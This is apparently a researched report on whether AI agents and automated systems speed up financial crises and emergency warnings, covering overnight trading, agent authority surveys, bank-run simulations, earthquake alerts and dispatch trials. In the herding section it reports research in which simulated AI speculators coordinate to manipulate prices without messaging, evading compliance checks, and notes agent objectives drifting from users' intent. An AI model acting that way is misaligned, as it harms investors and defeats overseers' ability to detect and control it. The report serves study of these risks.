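The bank had a few hours overnight between Thursday and Friday to find cash, but a bank can use so short a time only if it has prepared. It could have borrowed from the Federal Reserve against its bonds, but it had pledged little collateral there in advance, had not tested the procedure, and could not transfer more bonds quickly enough. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning, without waiting for the end of the business day.

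The authorities then used the weekend to work out their response, as they usually do in a bank failure. By Sunday evening they had decided to protect all the deposits and had announced a new lending programme for other banks, and on Monday customers could reach their money. If payments and markets had stayed open all weekend, officials would have had to make the same decisions while other banks were losing deposits. The longer share-trading hours leave the weekend almost intact, so officials would still have this time, but round-the-clock trading and payments would remove it.

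### Are longer hours worth it?

Gupta cites a Bloomberg analysis in *23×5 trading begins Dec 6* which found that a major story about a US-listed company broke outside exchange hours on nearly 44% of weeknights. The hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. accounted for about 5% of trading in S&P 500 futures but 14% of the daily variance in their price. Investors who held shares overnight could either hedge with futures or accept the next morning's price. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argues that longer hours let investors react sooner and so reduce the risk that builds up overnight. The variance figure supports this argument less than it seems to, because large price moves on little trading could come from a shortage of buyers as well as from important news.

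A simpler argument for longer hours is that they give investors abroad better access to US markets. Foreigners hold about 18% of US shares, and the new night session runs from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Singapore during the American winter, according to CNA's *Wall Street's 23-hour trading day opens new opportunities for Asian investors*. SIFMA reports that volume on the private night venues rose four- to fivefold within a month of South Korean investors regaining access in November 2025. Traders in Seoul have the most time to think during the night session because it falls in their daytime.

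Those investors find a thin market overnight. About 100 securities made up roughly 90% of the volume in the data SIFMA's participants saw. Spreads were about three times as wide as in the daytime on shares that traded every night, and 10 to 20 times as wide on less active shares. The NYSE cites an academic estimate that shows a smaller gap for frequently traded shares, with spreads of 28 basis points overnight and 20 in core hours. That average is weighted by volume, so the busiest shares count most, which may explain part of the difference.

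On some private venues, individuals supplied about 40% of the liquidity, which during the day comes mostly from professional market makers. Within ten seconds of a trade, prices had typically moved against these individuals enough to leave them with a loss. Like the London firms, they had outdated offers in the market, but they lacked the computers to cancel them. Better public price data and more professional market makers may help once the exchanges are open.

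Mondaq's *Overnight Equity Trading* (2026) advises brokers to test whether their surveillance and emergency procedures work while the people usually responsible are asleep. It notes that software set up for daytime patterns can miss unusual trading at night. Tired staff may miss it too. Mint's *Welcome to the world of 24-hour stock trading* (2024) recalls that the overnight trading venue Blue Ocean went down for hours during the market rout of August 2024. The company has since replaced its technology, but the outage shows that a market that advertises continuous access can fail when its customers most want to trade.

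There is also an economic argument for closing markets, separate from giving people time to check. *Comment on 24-hour Trading in U.S. Equity Markets* (Blonien and Ober, 2026) summarises a model in which large traders dislike holding unwanted shares overnight, so they trade heavily before the close, which brings buyers and sellers together. In the model, a daily closure of some length, possibly very short, always leaves traders better off than trading 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Nearly continuous trading does almost as well for large, active shares, while thinly traded shares benefit from a long closure and, in some cases, from a single auction a day.

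By that standard, the one-hour break may be enough for the biggest companies, although the model doesn't include the value of having time to repair a system or find an error. Blonien and Ober also find that exchanges competing for volume all end up open around the clock, whether or not this helps traders. On this account, an exchange that closed overnight because it thought its customers needed the break would lose business.

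## What do AI agents add to the speed of markets and banks?

The selling program in the 2010 crash had one order to complete and one rule for how fast to sell. It could not read the news, investigate why volume was rising or switch to another plan. An AI agent can do all of this. If a pension fund gives one the goal of limiting losses on bank shares, the agent might read a bank's filings and the day's news, estimate the cost of a default, compare selling the shares with buying insurance against a fall in their price, and place the orders.

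Most of today's agents run on large language models, which take seconds or minutes to write out their reasoning and instructions a piece at a time. A single second is 100,000 times as long as the ten-microsecond lead that could win a trading race in London, so an agent would lose to a far simpler program. But the agent can set the strategy by choosing that program's settings, such as the price at which to sell. The program then trades on those settings at its own speed, so a badly chosen one does harm faster than the agent can respond.

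Agents mainly save analysts' and managers' time. Suppose a fund needs six hours to study a bank's accounts, a day to get a committee's approval and two hours to sell its shares, for a total of 32 hours. An agent that does the study in five minutes cuts the total to about 26 hours. If the committee also lets the agent decide, the total drops to just over two hours. Most of the saving comes from letting the agent decide, and a more capable model would add little. Lending works the same way. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks, told PYMNTS, in *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), that a small business could hear about a loan within five minutes instead of 14 days. This is a seller's example rather than a measured average, and it assumes that no loan officer has to sign.

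### How much authority do firms give their agents?

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) shows that firms rarely give that permission. The Bank ran the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published it on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents.

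| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Roughly how many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make and carry out | 80% | 84 |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

Coding and office work were the most common uses. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can use several kinds of agent.

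These figures count each firm equally, whatever its size. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that the top ten respondents ran 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material. The 2% would therefore matter more if the two firms were large banks than if they were small lenders. The results are also self-reported, and the regulators warn against treating them as representative of the whole sector.

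Surveys elsewhere found fewer firms using agents. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% of the institutions that Hong Kong's securities regulator questioned in July and August used agents, and another 25% were piloting them. The uses included some trading-related work. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey in which about 21% of firms had gone beyond the pilot stage. These figures may be lower than the British 80% partly because the surveys differed in what they counted as an agent.

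In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, judged that firms still made limited use of agents in systemically important functions, those whose failure would disrupt many other firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives a reason to start early, noting that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

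Large trading firms are cautious as well. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to a Financial Times article that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Such a ban keeps a person involved in the decision, though that person may simply approve whatever the AI recommends.

### Would AI investors run on a fund?

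Because so few agents trade, researchers have to simulate what many of them would do. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin from May 2026, describes an experiment by the economists Kartik Anand, Sophia Kazinnik, Agnese Leonello and Ettore Panetti. Several AI investors hold shares in a mutual fund, and each decides independently whether to redeem them for cash. Redeeming brings a small but certain return. An investor who stays risks getting nothing if the fund defaults.

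Whether the fund fails depends on how many investors leave and on economic fundamentals, which are the underlying conditions that determine how likely a default is. If fundamentals are weak enough, the fund fails whatever investors do. If they are strong enough, it would survive even if everyone left, so investors have no good reason to leave. In between, each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. For example, suppose a fund with 100 investors fails once 40 have left. An investor who expects ten others to leave should stay, and one who expects 80 to leave should hurry out. If all the investors share either expectation, the fund survives or fails as they expected.

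The economists had two types of AI system play this game. One was Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of what each choice pays and corrects it after every result. For a single decision like this one, the correction takes the form

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate),

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. The other type was a language model, which read about the situation in a prompt and reasoned its way to a decision, without learning from earlier payoffs.

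When fundamentals were strong, all the Q-learning investors redeemed and none of the language models did. The economists attribute the needless run to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. In a made-up example, staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.8, while redeeming always pays 1. With α at 0.5, one default cuts the program's estimate for staying from 1.8 to 0.9. Redeeming now looks better, so the program rarely stays again and seldom gets the good results that would correct its estimate. Many programs can separately learn to redeem in this way, causing a run in which they all lose.

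The language models made different decisions when fundamentals were middling, although they were identical and had the same instructions. The economists used another language model to classify the written reasoning, and found that the investors' decisions followed from what they predicted the others would do. Economic theory allows for either a run or no run in this range, and the prompt gave no reason to prefer one. As fundamentals improved, more of the models predicted that the others would stay, and fewer redeemed. In the imaginary fund above, 30 departures would do no lasting damage, while 45 would leave the other 55 investors with nothing. So a supervisor who knew which model and prompt every investor used might still not be able to predict whether the fund would survive.

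The economists then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fundamentals. The models' beliefs converged and the models made the same choice, whereas the Q-learning programs did not respond to the information. The bulletin presents such private signals as a possible remedy for instability. This is only partly convincing, because the investors could also agree to leave, and the fund would then collapse.

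The investors in this experiment had the same goal in the same environment, so the difference in their behaviour came from how the systems make decisions. The experiment can't show how often real funds would face such a run, since real investors include people, and fund managers can suspend redemptions. It also measures the share of investors who leave, not how fast they leave. The two types are less distinct in practice, because a firm could give its language-model agent a record of past losses to consult, which might bring back some of the hot stove effect.

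According to the bulletin, algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share trading in the US and other major markets. That is close to common estimates for all algorithmic trading, including programs that follow written rules, so it probably overstates the share that uses machine learning. A high share would still be compatible with the survey's low figures for agents, because a program can learn a trading rule from data without planning anything.

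### Project Logos

In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank pointed to its scenario analysis and to planned tests of herding, in which many investors make the same trade at the same time. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios.

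In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said the partners in this work want to understand which aspects of an agent's design could cause herding (Breeden, 2026). They can also test remedies, such as building public policy goals into the agents' objectives or adding a kill switch for the whole market. A simulated market could capture how one agent's sale lowers the price to which the next agent responds, which the ECB game leaves out. Breeden reported no findings, and in late November Business Quarter still described the project as work in progress.

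### Could a crisis outrun the authorities?

Daníelsson's forecast that crises will shrink from days or weeks to minutes or hours comes from work with Andreas Uthemann, an economist at the Bank of Canada. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), they start from the choice every investor faces in turmoil, whether to run or stay. Running pays better the more others run, so each investor has to guess what the rest will do, and AI systems would do this sooner. That could calm a small shock but speed up a severe one, and the run would end before officials, who need meetings to agree on emergency loans, had reached a decision. Daníelsson and Uthemann therefore suggest that central banks use AI themselves and set up pre-authorised lending that starts automatically once stated conditions are met.

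The argument holds only if agents have the authority to sell, and for now few do. But companies set that limit and can change it within months. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Competition could speed up the change, because a firm that waits for its committee to approve a sale while rivals' agents sell will get a worse price.

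Human deliberation slows some financial crises but not all, which limits the argument that AI agents will make crises faster. The 2010 flash crash and the run on Silicon Valley Bank were fast without AI agents, and agents can't shorten events that quick by much. They could save far more time on decisions that still go through analysts and committees, such as a pension fund's choice to leave a market or a bank's choice to stop lending to another bank. The argument is therefore strongest for large, slow institutions.

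The authorities have some control over how slow they remain. Breeden suggests that central banks could use agents to monitor markets, and the FCA's *The Mills Review* calls for AI tools that detect risks building up across the system. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), however, 40% of firms reported advanced use of AI, against 20% of regulators. Better monitoring would also save little time if the officials who can approve a loan still needed three hours to meet.

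With AI agents, interpreting market moves might even take longer than before. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier argues that agents may learn how people think while people still can't predict what agents will do. Officials would then see a sell-off at once but struggle to tell why it was happening, as traders did in the 2010 flash crash. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) recommends simpler central bank rules and separate markets where people could still trade if the agents' markets failed. People may not fully understand one another's trading either, but Brunnermeier argues that they at least share the concepts they would need to explain themselves.

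### Do different agents make the same trades?

A rapid sell-off also requires many agents to sell at once. Breeden warns that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, particularly if their objectives drift from what their users intended. Jonathan Hall, then about to leave the Financial Policy Committee, raised a related concern in November. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he compared agents to employees or fund managers who may not do what their clients want, a very old problem, and called for good governance but not for new rules. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall also saw risks of collusion between agents and of harm to liquidity.

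The International Monetary Fund warned in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 that AI could make markets more efficient on ordinary days but more volatile under stress. It noted that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed ones took more than a year. Frequent trading means that a change in a fund's strategy reaches the market sooner, though it is not the same as herding.

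Variety could dampen all this. If agents use different models, some may buy what others sell. How much this helps depends on how far their decisions move together. Suppose N agents each buy or sell amounts that vary equally, with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The standard deviation of their average trade is then

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If the decisions of 100 agents are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), their average trade varies only a tenth as much as a single agent's, since most of the trades cancel out. If the correlation is 0.3, it varies 55% as much, and going from 100 agents to 1,000 makes almost no difference. Adding agents therefore does little to reduce the variation unless they also make decisions differently.

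There are several reasons to doubt that ρ would be near zero. In the UK survey, the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, as Lewis Silkin notes. Different models also receive the same news. Anna Nordstrom of the New York Fed warned that similar data and models could lead traders to the same decisions, according to Bloomberg's *AI and 24-Hour Trading Test Rules Governing Currency Markets* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a concern among industry and academic experts that shared suppliers can make firms fail together even if their models differ. For example, an outage at one cloud company could stop many agents at once and remove buyers from the market, even if no agent had decided to sell.

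The ECB experiment also complicates the case for variety. Identical language models disagreed when they had the same information but agreed when each had its own. Different inputs can therefore make agents' decisions more alike, provided the inputs are all rough measurements of the same thing. Different goals and time horizons might do more to keep agents from making the same trades, since an agent investing for 30 years has less reason to sell when prices fall for an afternoon than one that must report a profit every day.

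Agents might also trade in the same direction on purpose. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on AI speculators that coordinate to exploit investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The speculators can buy first to start a rise, wait for these investors to push prices higher, and sell to them near the top. According to 凤凰网, simulated programs arrived at similar manipulation without communicating, just by responding to one another's trades. Compliance officers therefore could not detect it by searching for messages between firms.

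### Agents that move customers' deposits

Banks may face fast agents even if they deploy none themselves, because their customers may use them. Breeden says that consumers have so far used agents mainly for recommendations and completed the transactions themselves, but technology and payment companies are working to automate the transactions too. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that legitimate agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports.

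Many customers keep their money in a bank that looks unsafe because moving it is a nuisance or because they haven't heard the news. An agent removes both obstacles. Suppose a bank has £20 billion of deposits, and a tenth of that belongs to customers who have told their agents to withdraw it if the bank looks unsafe. A worrying report at 2 a.m. could trigger £2 billion of withdrawals by morning. If the bank had £1 billion in cash, it would have to find the other £1 billion while most of its managers were asleep. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted and the report turned out to be false.

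Easy switching has benefits too. The Mills Review, as PYMNTS quotes it, expects agents to help customers who rarely change banks and so miss better offers. Customers who move money for a slightly higher interest rate need not cause a run, since they won't all prefer the same offer at the same time. Agents could make runs less likely by spreading savings over several banks in advance, so that deposit insurance covers every balance. But companies with payrolls to meet often hold far more than the insured limit, so their agents would still have good reason to withdraw money early.

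Banks can slow these withdrawals by checking who is behind them, but Barr notes that a bank may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an agent. Business Quarter reports that some institutions already restrict outside software's automated access to accounts. This gives a bank's managers more time because customers have to log in and decide for themselves. The restriction would have to be in place before a run, since cutting off agents during one would give everyone else a reason to join it.

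## How do automated systems save time in detecting and reporting emergencies?

Earthquake warning systems save time by detecting earthquakes sooner and spreading warnings faster, without waiting for anyone's approval. Software also looks for wildfires, forecasts floods and analyses emergency calls, but in those cases a person usually still decides what to do.

### From the first tremor to the alert

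An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P-waves travel at about 6 km per second and rarely do much damage. S-waves travel at about 3.5 km per second and bring the strong shaking. Sensors near the source can record the P-waves before the S-waves reach towns further away. Electronic messages travel faster than both, so a warning can reach those towns before the strong shaking starts.

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) earthquake warning system for the West Coast, relies partly on a rule-based program called EPIC. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (Marcou, Lux and colleagues, 2025) describes how EPIC works. At each station, it compares the average strength of the latest signal with the average over a longer period, and registers a trigger when the ground suddenly starts moving much more. Once at least four triggers fit a single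 earthquake, EPIC searches a map grid for the most likely location. It then estimates the magnitude from the largest ground movement in up to four seconds of data, and revises its estimates as often as once a second.

ShakeAlert's partners send alerts wherever predicted earthquake shaking exceeds a threshold. Officials chose that threshold beforehand, so the alerts need no further approval. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the same signal automatically slows BART commuter trains.

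The warning time at a given place is

warning time = arrival of the S-waves − time to issue the alert − time to deliver it.

S-waves travelling at 3.5 km/s reach a town 100 km from the source in about 29 seconds. If detection and processing take 8 seconds and delivery takes 5, people in the town have about 16 seconds left. The median time needed to drop, take cover and hold on is 9 seconds. If someone spent 15 seconds checking the alert before it was sent, people in the town would have less than one second to act.

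| Distance from the source | S-waves arrive after | Warning without a check | Warning with a 15-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 14 seconds | 1 second | None (14 seconds late) |
| 100 km | 29 seconds | 16 seconds | Under 1 second |
| 150 km | 43 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 200 km | 57 seconds | 44 seconds | 29 seconds |

Delaying an earthquake alert by 15 seconds for a check extends the radius within which it arrives too late from about 46 km to 98 km, which more than quadruples the area. People 200 km away would still be warned in time, but the shaking there is usually weaker.

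Marcou and colleagues replayed recordings of the two large earthquakes that struck Turkey on 6 February 2023 through EPIC, and added delivery delays based on data from MyShake, a phone app that distributes ShakeAlert's warnings. EPIC issued its first alert 4.6 seconds after the start of the first earthquake and 10.4 seconds after the start of the second, which had fewer stations nearby. In the second earthquake, about 30% of the alerts to people in the most violent shaking would have arrived after the S-waves, and more sensors would have saved those people more time than a faster computer.

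Very large earthquakes sometimes allow more time than the formula predicts, because the fault keeps breaking for a minute or longer. At a station in Antakya, 133 km from where the first earthquake began, the simulated alert came 25 seconds before the S-waves but 64 seconds before the worst shaking. A 15-second check would have left enough time to take cover there. But the person doing the check could not have known how large the earthquake would become while it was still growing. EPIC's magnitude estimate never rose above 6.7, while the true magnitude was 7.8.

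A low alert threshold can make up for such underestimates. Seismologists grade local shaking on the Modified Mercalli scale, on which level 3 is weak and level 7 very strong. In the simulation of the first earthquake, alerts with a threshold of 3 or 4 reached practically everyone who experienced level 7 or above. With a threshold of 5, they missed 52% of the people at level 7 and all of Antakya, where the shaking exceeded level 9. But a low threshold also sends many people alerts for earthquakes they barely feel, and they may start to ignore them. Officials have months to choose a threshold, so human judgement is far more useful here than in the seconds after an earthquake begins.

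No threshold removes all the errors. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) show in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that local shaking varies too much to predict reliably, even when the magnitude and location are correct. They expect missed alarms to be more common than false ones.

### Two billion phones instead of seismometers

Many countries cannot afford a dense network of seismometers. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses the motion sensors in phones instead. When a stationary phone detects a P-wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google's servers. Mostafa Mousavi, a seismologist who helped develop the system, explains in Simon (2026), *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, that the servers compare the pattern of shaking phones with how seismic waves spread. This helps distinguish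 an earthquake from thunder, which can also shake many phones at once.

Google's Android earthquake alert system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries, according to *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025). By March 2024, it had issued alerts for 1,279 events, and three of those (about 0.2%) were false alarms, according to Live Science. Thunderstorms caused two of them, and a mass notification that made phones vibrate caused the third. After a later false alarm in Brazil, Google switched off the alerts there, Android Central reported, so people intervened only after the mistake had reached the public.

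In user feedback, 36% of people said the alert came before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. Of the people who received an alert, 85% felt shaking. Live Science misreports this as 85% of people who experienced an earthquake receiving an alert. The survey could not measure that, because it was sent with the alerts and did not reach anyone the system missed.

The worst miss came in the first Turkish earthquake of February 2023, when Google's system estimated a magnitude of 4.5 to 4.9. The actual magnitude was 7.8, which means the earthquake released over 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts, which sound a loud alarm even on a silenced phone. About ten million people could have received one. Another half a million got a quieter message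 meant for light shaking, which was unlikely to wake anyone at 4:17 in the morning.

*Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* describes a separate network, run through an app that people choose to install, that gave some users nearly a minute's notice of the same earthquake, so the problem was not the use of phones itself. Google's engineers later changed their algorithm and simulated the earthquake again, and the new version produced ten million top-level alerts. But they already knew the right answer, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the system would handle the next large earthquake.

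Real earthquakes have since provided better tests. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho et al., 2026) reports that Google's system detected a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025 within 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. A harder test came on 24 June 2026 in Venezuela, which has no national warning system. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck, followed about 39 seconds later by one of magnitude 7.5. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026) reports that the first warnings went out about nine seconds after the first earthquake began. The system mistook the two earthquakes for one large event, but still sent nearly 1.4 million top-level alerts.

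More than 2,000 people died. Simon suggests that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred others, but does not explain the basis for that number. The Next Web says it is too soon to know.

Google halved the median error of its first magnitude estimate in three years, from 0.50 to 0.25, according to *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025). But in Turkey in 2023, the error was about three magnitude units. The median mostly reflects ordinary earthquakes, which far outnumber those that kill thousands, so it can be low even when the errors for the deadliest earthquakes are large.

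### The earthquake that never happened

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received phone alerts instructing them to drop, cover and hold on. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that, to his knowledge, the system had never before reported a nonexistent earthquake, although it had overestimated real ones.

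The USGS (2026) said in a preliminary explanation in January that the software had misread signals from five stations near the California-Nevada border as an earthquake. Three stations gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals failed to stop the alert.

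EPIC, for example, requires four triggers. Suppose each station has a one in 1,000 chance of a false trigger at a given moment. If the stations fail independently, the chance that four particular stations do so together is one in a trillion. But if a single fault, also with a one in 1,000 chance, can falsely trigger three of them at once, only one more false trigger is needed, and the chance rises to one in a million. Requiring more stations helps little if they all send their data over the same line.

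A person looking at the map might have noticed that other stations nearby had recorded nothing, but probably not within 15 seconds. The report was gone from the USGS website by 8:20 (KFI AM 640, *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US*, 2025), and the agency cancelled the alert on social media at 8:45 (SFist, 2025). Faster cancellation would have helped people without delaying any real warning. California lawmakers demanded an explanation (Graff, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, 2025). The USGS is now changing how its software recognises false triggers, but still requires alerts to go out extremely quickly.

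### Smoke and rising water

People usually have minutes to check a wildfire alert before acting on it. In California, a machine-learning model searches for smoke in images from more than 1,000 cameras, and staff at the state fire agency look at the images before sending a crew. Time magazine reported in 2023 that the model found 77 fires in its first two months before anyone had called 911. The model saves the most time on fires in remote places or at night, because people are unlikely to see the smoke.

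Whether staff can check every alert depends on how often the system raises false alarms. For example, 1,000 cameras that each take one picture a minute would produce 1.44 million pictures a day. If the model wrongly flags smoke in one picture in 100,000, staff would get about 14 false alarms a day and could easily look at each one. If it does so in one in 1,000, which is still 99.9% accuracy on smoke-free pictures, they would get 1,440 a day, or one a minute, and someone would have to check them around the clock.

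A fire service needs to know how many false alarms a system produces over a whole season, as well as how many minutes it saves. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026), a review of 198 studies of automated emergency response, identifies limited testing of decision algorithms as a persistent problem. Liu, Chu and Feng graded each study partly on whether it reported delays, false alarms and missed alarms.

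People can have days to prepare for a river flood. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) tested a machine-learned model developed at Google. On a measure that combines false and missed alarms, its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as a leading existing system's same-day estimates. With five days' warning, a forecaster who spends an hour comparing the forecast with local reports uses less than 1% of that time. A flash flood may arrive within an hour of the rain, so the same check could take all the time available.

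### Why a faster model did not make dispatchers faster

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient's chance of survival falls with every minute without chest compressions. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from the caller's description, then talk the caller through compressions. Researchers in Copenhagen trained a model to recognise arrests from call audio. On recordings of past calls, the model took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, compared with 54 for the dispatchers, and it found more of the arrests.

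*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg et al., 2021) tested whether this advantage carried over to live calls. Between September 2018 and the end of 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. A computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see an alert.

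| | Alert shown | No alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in which the model suspected an arrest | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference in recognition was small enough to be due to chance, and dispatchers who saw the alert were not significantly faster either. One likely reason is that they had little room to improve. Without the alert they missed only 32 of the 336 arrests, and they may already have recognized many of the others by the time the model detected them.

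Another likely reason is that seven in eight alerts were false. At that rate, a sensible dispatcher would respond to an alert by asking the caller more questions, which the standard protocol already required. The model saved time on detection, but the dispatcher still had to interpret the call and decide what to do. It is not possible to tell from the trial how the alert would have worked if dispatchers had trusted it more, or if they had been able to see what in the call had triggered it.

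The trial used speech technology from 2018, and suppliers have since moved on to other parts of the job. Some products now transcribe and translate emergency calls while a dispatcher stays on the line, and others take calls themselves. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that more than a dozen US emergency call centres were using an AI voice assistant from the company Aurelian for non-urgent matters such as noise complaints and parking violations. This assistant is closer to an AI agent than the Danish model was, because it conducts the conversation and passes on a report. If a call turns out to be an emergency, the assistant is supposed to transfer it to a person at once.

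An automated assistant that handles minor calls saves time by shortening the queue, not by making dispatchers decide faster. As with any queue, removing calls helps most when dispatchers have almost no time to spare. But a caller who sounds calm or describes a real emergency as minor may lose time talking to the assistant.

### How accurate does a damage report have to be?

After a hurricane, emergency managers need to know which buildings are damaged and which roads are open. Drones can photograph an area quickly, but a team may return with 350 gigabytes of images, far more than anyone can review in a few hours. Researchers at Texas A&M University trained a machine-learning system called CLARKE to grade the damage. During Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*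 (2025).

Satellites can cover a wider area. *HASTE* (2026) reports that after the 2023 wildfire on Maui, Hawaii, a Microsoft laboratory received satellite images of Lahaina at 9 a.m. Pacific time and delivered its damage assessment by 1 p.m. The laboratory found 1,700 damaged buildings with an accuracy of about 97%. The four hours do not include the wait for the images, which faster analysis would not have shortened.

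Emergency managers would accept accuracy far below 97%. In tabletop exercises in Florida, where they talked through an imaginary disaster, participants were open to using results that were only 50% accurate if they got them within a day, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*. The CLARKE team had worried that errors might do harm and was surprised at how well practitioners tolerated them. Practitioners who trained on the system showed little interest in its accuracy and asked instead whether the results would fit their existing procedures.

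Whether 50% accuracy is good enough depends on the kind of error. If the only grades were "damaged" and "undamaged", a coin toss would do as well. If there are several grades and the wrong answers are mostly one grade off, the map can still show which streets were hit hardest. Government Technology reports that an AI damage survey tested in Kansas City was 96% accurate on a five-grade scale when answers one grade off counted as correct. But a program that gave every building a three would be correct by that measure for all buildings graded two, three or four, so the figure means little without the number of buildings in each grade.

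The Florida participants' choice makes sense for a first map, because a crew sent to an undamaged house can drive on to the next one. It would make less sense for a decision that nobody revisits, such as refusing a family aid. The exercises also involved no real victims, and people may become less tolerant of errors after an error sends rescuers to the wrong street.

*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) reports that CLARKE's building assessments worked well on all eight missions that photographed buildings in a 2026 exercise. Six of those missions were in Florida, which features heavily in the system's training images, so it may not work as well in places that look different. The system also misjudged some buildings because of the light and failed to classify one large, undamaged building. Its road assessments were not yet ready for use, and the researchers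 insist on human oversight. Since the first results arrive within minutes and relief work lasts for days, people can correct the map while crews are already using it.

### How much of this do emergency managers use?

The research organisation RAND found 1,179 AI products that could help US emergency managers, from 717 companies (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*). About 53% were for responding to disasters, 36% for recovery and 12% for preparing. But most state and local emergency offices were still in the earliest stages of adopting AI, and those that had begun tended to be larger and richer.

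Some products would be hard to rely on in a disaster. Most need a continuous internet connection, which a storm can cut. Also, 68% of the companies do not advertise 24-hour technical help, so an office might get no support if its system fails at night.

*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), written for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, draws on workshops and interviews with 49 people. They proposed 40 uses for AI and thought the most pressing were planning and keeping track of an unfolding situation. Many also wanted help with grant applications and budgets, which would free hours for preparation but save no time during an emergency. Participants doubted the accuracy of current models and worried about losing oversight and weakening human judgement.

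The smallest offices have difficulty keeping a person in the loop. Greenberg and Anderson cite figures showing that more than half of local emergency agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. If a wildfire model detects smoke at 3 a.m. and an office's only employee has to confirm the alarm, confirmation will be delayed until that person wakes up.

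## What has human approval of public warnings cost, and what has it prevented?

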